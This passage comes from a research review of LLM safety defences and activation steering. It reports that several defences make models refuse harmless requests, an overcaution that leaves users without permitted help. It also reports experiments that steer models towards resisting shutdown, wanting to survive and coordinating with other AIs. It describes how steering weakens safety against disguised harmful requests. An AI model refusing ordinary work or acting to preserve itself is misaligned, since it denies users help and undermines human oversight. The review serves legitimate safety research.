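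One way to compare the early phrase with SafeRemind is to divide the fall in harmful compliance by the rise in over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the early phrase removed 2.5 points of harmful compliance for each added point of over-refusal, and SafeRemind removed 1.2. The two were nearly equal on the other three models: 1.4 for the early phrase against 1.6 for SafeRemind on Olmo, 0.5 against 0.4 on Phi, and 1.0 against 1.2 on GPT-OSS-20B. The early phrase is therefore at least competitive, and it needs no monitoring, but it had a marked advantage on only one of the four models. The methods also use different wording, and the short question that Ri and colleagues used is much weaker than the original reminder, so their test may understate what later insertion can do.

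The larger problem is that all three defences mostly made the models refuse more of everything. With each defence, Phi-4-Reasoning refused a larger share of the harmless requests than of the harmful ones (71.9% and 68.1% with SafePath-ZS, for example). The requests were deliberately difficult, but a defence that recognised harm should have increased refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones.

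Ri and colleagues also tested six defences that retrain the model. Across all nine defences and four models, none of the 36 combinations reduced both kinds of error. Over-refusal rose in 32 of them. Most of the other four reduced over-refusal but increased compliance with harmful requests. For example, training with a method called STAR-1 cut GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%.

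The inserted text also did not make the models reconsider more often, although SafeRemind's design assumes that it does. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the average number of switches of direction per trace fell from 0.66 to 0.14 or less under all three inference-time defences. Most of the other models switched less often too.

The tests didn't include SafeThink, SafeToken or Any-Depth Alignment. SafeThink and Any-Depth Alignment may avoid some of the over-refusal because they leave a response alone unless a check detects harm. But PSR also has a check, and Phi-4-Reasoning's refusals of harmless requests still rose by 32 points. PSR's check relies on the model's own judgement of its text, while SafeThink uses a separate safety classifier and the stronger version of Any-Depth Alignment uses a trained probe.

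## How long steering has to last

REACT edits only one hidden state, but most steering methods, like that of Panickssery and colleagues, edit the hidden states at every token of the answer. According to *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), continuous steering makes text less fluent as the change in behaviour grows. If a short edit could produce the same change, the model would write most of its answer without steering.

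Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which starts applying an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of tokens. The shortest version applies the vector only at that last prompt token. They expected brief steering to work because a written instruction can guide the whole answer even though it takes up only a few positions near the start of the text.

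### Imitating an extra prompt token

Zhu and Zhu proved that, in a simplified setting, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof concerns a single attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. The head gives each earlier token a value v, the information it passes on, and a weight a, which also depends on the token that is looking back. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

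output = Σ a v / Σ a

An added prompt token with weight a_p and value v_p adds a_p v_p to the top of this fraction and a_p to the bottom. The last existing token, with weight a_n and value v_n, can make the same contribution as both tokens together if an edit changes its weight to a_n + a_p and its value to

(a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

Take a_n = 1, a_p = 3, v_n = 0 and v_p = 4. The edited token then needs a weight of 1 + 3 = 4 and a value of (0 + 12)/4 = 3. If the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 6 and an average value of 1, the outputs are:

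| | Rest of prompt | Last token | Added token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | weight 6, value 1 | weight 1, value 0 | – | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Token added | weight 6, value 1 | weight 1, value 0 | weight 3, value 4 | 18/10 = 1.8 |
| Last token edited | weight 6, value 1 | weight 4, value 3 | – | 18/10 = 1.8 |

A single vector has to change both the weight and the value. Moving the last token's hidden state three quarters of the way towards the added token's state gives the right value, 3, but a weight of about 2.3 instead of 4. The weight is the exponential of a score, which is ln 1 = 0 for the last token and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the added one. Three quarters of the way between them, the score is 0.82, but a weight of 4 requires a score of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

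To make up the difference, the edit also moves the state in a direction that changes the score but not the value. The proof requires that such a direction exists. For a single head it usually does, because a head's values contain far fewer numbers than a hidden state, so many directions have no effect on them.

The result doesn't extend easily to a whole model. The weights depend on which later token is attending, so an edit that is right for one later token may be wrong for the next. For example, if a later token gave the added token a weight of 1 instead of 3, the ideal value would be 2, but the edit has already fixed it at 3. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds under some changes of this kind, and they give an upper limit on the error for the rest.

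The proof also covers only one layer and holds the surrounding hidden states fixed, but in a real model the edit changes states in later layers. Even within one layer, every head receives the same edit, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case where two heads can each be matched separately but not together. Their experiments on behaviour use ordinary difference-of-averages vectors, which only partly align with the vectors the proof requires. The proof is therefore a reason to try brief steering, but it can't explain the results.

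A related calculation shows that a brief edit isn't necessarily a gentle one. To replace edits of strength λ at several positions with one edit at a single position, the strength should be roughly

β = λ × (total weight of all the positions) / (weight of the single position)

If two positions have a quarter and three quarters of the weight, editing only the first requires a strength of 4λ. With 128 equally weighted positions, editing only one would require 128λ. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength this formula predicts brought the attention output closer to that of continuous steering than any other strength tested did. Zhu and Zhu didn't use the formula to set strengths in their main experiments because imitating continuous steering too closely could also reproduce its damage.

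### Brief and continuous steering compared

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three tasks, the models had to answer harmful requests safely, express positive sentiment or be polite. In the other two, they had to give the final answer to a maths problem in a particular format. Zhu and Zhu steered the models either by adding a vector to the hidden state or with COAST, which turns the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector while keeping the hidden state's length the same. They measured general ability by accuracy on the maths problems for the formatting tasks, and with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, for the others.

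Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less harm to general ability. On harmful requests, a short span of steering gave OLMo 3 7B most of the gain in safety, and steering for longer added a little more safety but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy more. Steering for five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering for one, but reduced ability somewhat more. Continuous steering had the strongest effect in some settings, so a developer who cares only about the target behaviour might prefer it.

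One-sentence prompts, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the two answer formats, while steering had the stronger effect on safety and the other format. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared brief steering with continuous steering that weakens over time or adapts its strength to the text. Several of these schedules changed the target behaviour more than brief steering did, but none consistently did better on both behaviour and ability.

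The way Zhu and Zhu chose strengths may have disadvantaged continuous steering. For each setting, they took the layer and strength with the greatest effect on 50 tuning examples, provided the model kept at least 80% of its unsteered general score. For the additive method, they tried only four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the normal length of a hidden state. They didn't try 0.3, for example, which might suit continuous steering well.

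The safety task also included only harmful requests, and MMLU-Pro doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless ones. A good MMLU-Pro score after a one-token edit is therefore no evidence that over-refusal stayed low. REACT's ungated one-token edit doubled refusals of harmless requests.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compared brief and continuous steering, using vectors trained for each. Their brief version edits the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The steering was meant to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. They gave steering a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well the answer included the concept and how relevant and fluent it was. The table shows steering scores and accuracy on a short set of school maths problems, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

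| Model | Measure | No steering | Written prompt | Four prompt tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Maths accuracy | 79.0% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 5.6% |
| | Steering score | – | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Maths accuracy | 93.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| | Steering score | – | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Maths accuracy | 97.0% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 6.9% |
| | Steering score | – | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.90 |

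Continuous steering left the models almost unable to solve these maths problems. Steering only four tokens preserved much more of this ability, but it also had a lower steering score in the two Gemma models, so part of the benefit may come from steering less effectively. The evidence for brief steering is clearest in Qwen2.5 32B, where it had a higher steering score than continuous steering and preserved far more maths ability. Some of that higher score is probably due to better writing, since the score includes fluency and relevance. A written prompt did better than both kinds of steering on every measure in the table.

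The four-token vectors did better with ordinary short instructions, scoring 0.80, 0.91 and 1.10 on the three models, compared with 0.77, 0.89 and 0.98 for continuous steering and 0.70, 1.08 and 1.06 for prompting. In a smaller test, applying vectors to the whole prompt made the concept most prominent but gave the worst overall scores.

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for continuous steering can't just be applied to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best direction is different and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu used ordinary vectors successfully, but they chose a new strength for each duration. Their targets were also broad behaviours such as politeness, while Bao and colleagues wanted the model to mention one of hundreds of specific concepts. A brief edit with an ordinary vector may be enough to change an answer's tone but not to introduce an unrelated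 subject.

### Behaviour that appears long after the edit

A refusal is an easy test for brief steering, because the first word can determine whether the model refuses. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, an edit to the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it continued the refusal by itself. A behaviour that appears only at the end of an answer is a better test.

The two formatting tasks use MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and require the model to reason first and then give its answer on a final line. In one task the answer must be in a box, made with a standard typesetting command, and in the other it must be plain text. Zhu and Zhu built each vector from 50 problems by comparing prompts with and without the format instruction. They chose the layer and strength on another 50 and tested the edit on the remaining 400. The judging model accepted an answer only if the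 required line came at the very end, so using the format somewhere in the reasoning didn't count.

Steering only the first one or five tokens influenced that final line, even though the model could write up to 4,096 tokens. Prompting worked well for the boxed format but less well for plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency. That makes plain text the harder test, and brief steering did better than prompting on it.

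This is the best evidence that a brief edit can control something other than the opening of an answer, but it covers only two formats on one kind of problem. The vectors also come from prompts that contain the format instruction, so the edit may give the model much the same information as the instruction would, and a model can normally retain that information for thousands of tokens. The result is therefore a weaker test of whether a brief edit can maintain a behaviour that tends to fade, such as caution during a long and persuasive conversation.

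A brief edit can also make a model reason before it answers. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many features, to find those that become more active when a model is prompted to reason step by step. They then asked six chat models for direct answers and strengthened one such feature only at the first generation step.

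Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step. Its steered answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 before steering and 234 with the step-by-step prompt. All six models gained at least 25 points on these problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the same steering made little difference or lowered accuracy, by as much as nine points in Gemma 3 4B. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPQA accuracy in every model, but many of those answers were around 500 tokens long, so a length limit may have cut some off before they reached a conclusion.

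These gains probably depend less on the model retaining information about the edit than the formatting results do, because once the model has written the first step of a solution, the next step is the natural continuation.

### How the effect outlasts the edit

The formatting effect could have lasted through changed words or through the results stored for the edited positions. REACT's gain came almost entirely from one changed word, but a single word seems less likely to determine the format of an answer hundreds of tokens later.

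*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found effects through both routes. The models wrote several short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser steered each model towards a positive or negative mood while it dealt with one of the places, then turned the steering off and asked which place it would choose.

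More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered place. To measure how much of this came from the text, Berg and Kaiser ran the same text through the model again without steering, which replaced the stored results with ordinary ones. The text alone still influenced the choice, but the original stored results added to the effect. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the passages without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it reprocessed them. The text was identical in every condition, but the choice still shifted in five of the seven models.

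The effect was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. Concentrating a fixed total amount of steering in one exposure tended to work better than spreading it over several. But each exposure was a whole turn of conversation, so this doesn't show that steering a single token would be enough.

A much shorter edit can also affect later tokens through stored results, at least over a short distance. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit just before a model wrote a number changed its answer from 17 to 15. The first digit was 1 in both answers, so the text couldn't have caused the second digit to change. Exchanging some of the stored results between the edited and unedited runs partly shifted the model's preference for the second digit or restored the original answer. *KV Cache Steering for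 Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same route to steer a model. Its method edits the stored results once, after the model has read the prompt, and later tokens then use them.

Vitenko (2026) presents evidence against a large role for stored results. The paper's method, *VERS*, makes reasoning models spend less time rechecking their work by adding a vector, equal in length to the hidden state, at paragraph breaks in the reasoning trace. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers by Qwen3-1.7B (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without steering, keeping the words the same.

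Immediately after a steered break, steering typically made the next token 793 times more probable. Everywhere else, steering could act only through stored results, and the typical ratio of a token's probability with steering to its probability without was 1.00. There, 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. About 22 tokens per answer fell outside that range, and a change to one of them could still matter at a decision point. Even so, the stored results had very little influence, given how strong the edit was and how often it was repeated.

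The difference from Berg and Kaiser's result may depend on whether information at the edited positions is useful for predicting later tokens. Their final question asked about the places in the steered passages, so those passages were relevant to the answer. Vitenko's vector mainly concerns how the next paragraph should begin, which is settled once the model writes its first word. A format instruction is more like the passages about places, because it becomes relevant again when the model writes its answer. This suggests that stored results could carry the formatting effect, but Zhu and Zhu's edit may also have changed the reasoning in ways that led to the right format. They could test this by taking the reasoning from a steered run, reprocessing it without the edit, and checking whether the model still finishes in the required format.

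If an edit mostly affects only the next word, a behaviour that can restart in every paragraph may need repeated steering. In Vitenko's unsteered runs, about 40% of paragraphs from the sixth onwards began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". Steering at every paragraph break, which edits only about 3% to 5% of tokens, reduced this to 0.5% or less up to the fiftieth paragraph. On a standard set of school maths problems, a version that began steering after 256 tokens shortened answers by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, where checking is more often useful, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

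## Losses in general ability under steering

In the experiments on duration, brief steering usually reduced a model's general ability less than continuous steering did. Most research on such losses, however, covers only steering that lasts for the whole answer, and measures abilities far from the target behaviour, such as factual knowledge, mathematics, fluency and following instructions.

### Choosing a strength under a loss budget

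Stronger steering tends to change the target behaviour more but also to do more damage to other abilities, so a result at one strength is a poor guide to how well a method works. Raj instead measured how far a behaviour could shift before a model lost more than a set amount of ability. Raj calls the set of largest behavioural gains, one for each limit on lost ability, the behaviour-capability frontier.

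Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. He steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

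Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, then measured ability on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). For each steering strength, Raj calculated the change in accuracy on each test with a 95% confidence interval, and took the lowest of the three lower bounds. A strength fits a loss budget of 3 points if that value is no lower than −3. From the strengths that fit, Raj kept the one with the largest behavioural gain, or left the model unsteered if none was useful.

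In this invented example, the gain is the rise in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Strength | Behavioural gain | Worst lower end, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | −4.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.18 | −9.0 |

A 1-point budget selects a strength of 0.5, a 3-point budget selects 1.0, and a 5-point budget selects 1.5.

Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if its behavioural gain was still clearly above zero and all three accuracy intervals stayed within the allowed limit.

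| Budget | Combinations steered | Kept the behavioural gain | Stayed within the budget | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural gains were almost the same on new questions, averaging 0.124 compared with 0.125 on the original ones. Under the strict budget, nearly all failures came from the ability tests.

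Part of the reason is that a harmless edit can fail a strict budget by chance. Suppose an edit does no real harm but changes whether the model is right on 3% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses on average. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.03/1,500), or about 0.45 points, so the lower end of the interval is about 0.88 points below the observed change. The edit therefore meets a 1-point budget only if the observed change is no worse than −0.12 points. That would happen about 61% of the time on one test, and about 22% on all three if the tests were independent. With a 3-point budget, the same edit would almost always pass.

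Selection adds to the problem because some settings fit the budget on the first set of questions by luck, which doesn't carry over to the second set. Raj accepts that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious intervals. The 3-point budget lets in stronger edits and allows them to do more damage, so the higher survival rate there doesn't mean those settings are gentler.

### Abilities outside the budget

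A budget limits losses only in the abilities it measures. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two datasets that were not used to select them, GSM8K (school maths problems) and WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text). Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63%.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is e^N, where N is the average negative log-likelihood used to train REACT's vector, so a 6.63% rise in perplexity means that N rose by about 0.064. The rise in perplexity was closely related to steering strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K.

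The GSM8K figure is fairly rough. Raj used 64 problems, so each is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall on their own. The average is more reliable than any single result, but it still depends on which problems were chosen, because Raj used the same 64 for every combination.

One plausible reason for the larger loss in maths is that a solution has many steps, so small drops in accuracy compound. If a model gets each of eight steps right 97% of the time, it solves 78% of the problems. At 95.5% per step, it solves 69%. Errors have little chance to compound in a multiple-choice question.

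Another kind of damage appeared in free writing, where some answers ran on too long. Raj gave the models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours and compared answers under negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven of them involved steering away from refusal.

When the models wrote answers, Raj steered every token from the start of the answer. We therefore can't assume that a single early edit, which would leave most of the solution unsteered, would cause the same loss on GSM8K. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, steering probably affected only the position where the model chose its answer. Those tests are closer to a brief edit, but they end before any effect on later text could appear.

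Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models at every layer and token, which typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% in relative terms. They contrast this with chat models, for which Arditi and colleagues had reported very little loss from the same operation. Because the removal applied to every token, an edit made only early in the answer may not cause the same loss.

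### Steering compared with prompting

A developer can often get the same change in behaviour by asking for it in the prompt instead of steering the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods (19 of activation steering, two of prompting and two of retraining) on the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2.

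The goal of steering was to work one of 500 concepts into the model's answers, and GPT-4o mini rated how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. Eleven metrics cover side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, attack success and over-refusal. The other three metrics cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

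Yang and colleagues combined the side effects by expressing each change as a share of that metric's full range, counting deterioration as positive, and taking the unweighted average. A combined score of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of a tenth of their full range.

Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger combined side effects, in both models and at every strength tested. One such method, A-PSR, learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Steering therefore remains an option for a developer who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give and will accept larger side effects.

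The losses in relevance and fluency differ widely between methods. The table shows scores on English instructions, with each method at the strength that best balanced the concept, relevance and fluency. Scores run from 0 to 2, and each cell gives the 2B model first and the 9B model second.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
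| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 / 1.45 | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| LoReFT (learned edit at four layers) | 1.21 / 1.23 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned vector) | 0.68 / 1.24 | 0.32 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |

In both models, the difference of averages, the standard way to build a steering vector, lost more in relevance and fluency combined than it gained on the concept. Prompting can also make answers less relevant. The fixed prompt told the model to mention the concept even if doing so made no sense, and the 9B model's answers strayed far from the question.

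The comparison may somewhat understate how well steering performs. Methods that edit one layer all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B model. The best layers Raj found were between 35% and 52% of the depth in three models and between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5, so layer 20 may well be too late in the 2B Gemma model. The scores for concept, relevance and fluency also come from a judge of modest reliability. In an earlier validation, its ratings correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between one human and another.

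Steering could also do more damage outside the language used for tuning. When the 2B model was steered with the difference of averages, it expressed the concept about as well under Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions as under English ones, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who checks only English answers could therefore miss more than half of the harm.

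SteerScope doesn't vary how long a method steers, so it can't show how much a single early edit would reduce general ability. ReFT-r1 and a similar method, SSV, edit every token except the marker that opens the text. LoReFT appears to edit only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and in the table it loses less fluency than ReFT-r1. This is weak evidence that early edits do less harm, because the two methods also differ in their training and in how many layers they change.

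### What equal weighting hides

A combined score of 0.12 could mean that all eleven metrics fell by 12% of their range, or that two fell by 66% and the other nine did not change. The second case would be far worse for anyone who relied on those two metrics.

Gains can also cancel losses in a combined score. If steering makes a model refuse more of everything, attack success might fall by 20 points while over-refusal rises by 20. The combined score would not change, even though this is the kind of shift that matters most in work on refusal. In SteerScope, the ranking of methods by over-refusal correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings by most other metrics.

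Benchmarks given equal weights in an average still don't count quite equally, because some scores have further to fall than others. A model that guesses on MMLU's four-option questions still gets about 25% right, so one that starts at 60% can lose only about 35 points, whereas its score on free-answer maths problems could fall to zero. On a bias benchmark, serious damage could even register as an improvement, because a model that can't understand the questions would tend to choose at random and so look less biased.

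Yang and colleagues checked whether their main conclusion about prompting depended on how the metrics were weighted by drawing a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, no other method had both a stronger effect and a smaller combined loss than prompting in 99.83% of draws for the 2B model and 99.92% for the 9B model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the shares fell to 88.61% and 92.07%. The conclusion therefore holds under most weightings of these eleven metrics, but a developer with one critical requirement should look at that metric separately.

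### How steering can draw attention away from the facts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, proposed a mechanism for some of this damage. The score that sets an earlier token's weight in an attention head compares a query q, computed for the token that is looking back, with a key k, stored for the earlier token:

score = (q · k) / √d

Here d is how many numbers each contains. Each weight is the exponential of its score, so adding the same amount to every score leaves each token's share of the attention unchanged.

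Luo and colleagues studied query steering, which adds a vector λr to the query instead of the hidden state. This changes each token's attention score by λ(r · k)/√d, where k is the token's key. Attention therefore moves towards tokens whose keys align with r, whether or not those tokens matter for the task. Luo and colleagues call this attention rerouting.

Take a maths problem in which one token gives a price, another gives the size of a tip, and ten others carry little information. The price and tip each have a score of 4, and each of the other tokens has a score of 0. The first row gives the resulting shares of attention, and the later rows show what happens when steering changes the scores:

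| | Change in scores (price, tip, others) | Price | Tip | Ten other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 45.8% | 45.8% | 8.4% |
| Steering | +0.5, −0.5, +2 | 45.7% | 16.8% | 37.5% |
| Steering, repaired | +0.5, −0.5, 0 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% |

Ordinary steering shifts over a third of the attention to tokens that don't help. The repair removes that shift but keeps the changed balance between the price and the tip, which may be what alters the behaviour.

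Real attention is similarly concentrated. Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, 80% of the attention went to fewer than 30 tokens, which they call focus tokens. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

The errors look much as this account would predict. One problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost wasn't provided. Over 100 GSM8K problems, the results were:

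| | Correct | Wrongly claimed that information was missing | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Query steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| SKOP | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

Steering lowered accuracy by 22 points, and 11% of the answers contained false claims that information was missing. These claims can account for at most half of the loss, although rerouting could also cause less obvious mistakes.

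### Repairing the steering vector

SKOP, the repair in the table, edits the steering vector before it is used, removing only the parts that move attention from focus tokens to other tokens. Luo and colleagues found that a simpler repair, removing every part that affects attention, largely stopped the steering from working.

To find those parts, they ran the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and recorded how the keys of focus tokens differed from those of other tokens. In each head, a few directions accounted for most of the differences. SKOP removes those directions from the steering vector with the same kind of subtraction that removes a refusal direction from a hidden state. It does this only in the 20% of heads where the vector would shift attention most.

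Llama 3.1 8B Instruct regained most of the lost ability. The truthfulness column shows one of the four target behaviours, and the other columns average ability over all four.

| | Truthfulness (target) | Precise instructions | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
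| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |

The losses without the repair are much larger than Raj's, even for the same basic method. Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength for its effect on the target, without limiting the damage, and applied contrastive activation addition at every layer instead of one. Their baselines therefore show the losses when a developer steers for maximum effect. A fairer test of SKOP would also compare it with query steering under a set limit on lost ability.

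Weaker steering alone doesn't explain SKOP's advantage. Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the risky heads to match the length of the repaired ones. This gave almost the same truthfulness score as SKOP (64.5 against 64.1), but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

They also split the vector in two and used each part separately to steer only the risky heads. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in ability, while the part that SKOP removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. This is good evidence that the gain and the loss can be separated, at least in those heads.

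The damage was worse when the model had to find a fact in a long text. With 16,000 tokens of context, the unsteered model retrieved a planted fact 97.8% of the time. Query steering towards a particular answer format reduced this to 72.6%, and SKOP brought it back up to 88.2%. At 1,000 tokens, all three rates were above 99%. A short maths benchmark can therefore miss a serious loss in a model people use to search long documents.

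Attention rerouting is unlikely to explain the whole loss. SKOP still lost nearly nine points on GSM8K, and the evidence covers only query steering. Most methods add a vector to a hidden state, which changes the queries, keys and values in attention as well as the feed-forward computations. Luo and colleagues do not establish how much of the damage from these methods comes from attention.

They steered while the model generated its answer, at every layer and in every head, so their results don't show how large the losses from a single early edit would be. There is reason to expect smaller losses, because a model uses a query only at the token that produced it and doesn't store it. Once query steering stops, later tokens use unedited queries. The earlier steering would still have some influence through the words it changed and the results stored at higher layers. Editing the hidden state would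 have a larger lasting effect, since it also changes the keys stored at the edited layer.

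## Changes in neighbouring behaviour under steering

Most research on steering has checked only general abilities, so it would miss changes in closely related behaviour, such as the rise in over-refusal under SafeToken and under REACT without its gate. Of the 12 earlier studies that Goyal and Daumé (2026) reviewed in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, eight checked fluency or benchmark scores, two looked at closely related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

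Goyal and Daumé argue that a steering method should pass all three of these tests:

- General: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control: closely related behaviour stays as it was. A model steered to answer more harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robustness: the related behaviour also survives adversarial inputs, or inputs unlike those used to make the vector.

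### Reducing over-refusal

In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared five methods. The first three were the difference of averages, the weights of a linear probe, and a vector trained to make good answers more probable (SSV). The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines the ideas behind the probe and SSV. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, starts from an over-refusal direction and removes part of its overlap with the direction for genuine refusals.

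The paper describes each edit as acting at one layer and one token position, chosen from the last five, so it is one of the few tests of how a brief edit affects neighbouring behaviour. It also uses the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests on a validation set, so the control test should have been fairly easy to pass.

The table gives percentages before steering and the range across the five methods after steering. The last column is based on 2,500 disguised versions of 100 harmful requests.

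| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Steering mostly preserved general abilities, although SSV lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method, and never by more than 10 points. Safety on disguised requests fell in all 20. Llama 3.1 8B's score on these requests started at 55 and fell by 19 to 30 points, or 35% to 55%. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to reduce robustness most.

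Goyal and Daumé tried to prevent this by including harmful requests, paired with refusals, among the examples used to make the vectors, but it made little difference. Without those examples, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 to 32 points on disguised requests.

### Why plain requests can hide the damage

Part of the contrast between plain and disguised requests may arise because the same change in log odds shifts a percentage near 50% more than one near 100%. Suppose steering lowers the log odds of a safe answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 for every harmful request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the log odds would fall from 3.48 to 2.48 for plain requests and from 0.20 to −0.80 for disguised ones. The share of safe answers would fall 5 points for plain requests, from 97% to 92%, and 24 points for disguised ones, from 55% to 31%.

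This is close to the 4- and 28-point losses that the difference of averages caused in that model. A developer who saw only the 4-point loss might dismiss it as noise. On this view, the control and robustness tests measure much the same damage, but a model that refuses nearly every plain request has so much margin that the damage barely shows.

A uniform push can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma 2 2B all five methods made the model slightly safer on plain harmful requests but less safe on disguised ones.

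Goyal and Daumé offer another explanation. When they plotted the hidden states, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model answer requests in that region would therefore make it answer the disguised ones too. The plots reduce each hidden state to two numbers, so they are only suggestive, but this explanation fits the Gemma result better than the uniform push does.

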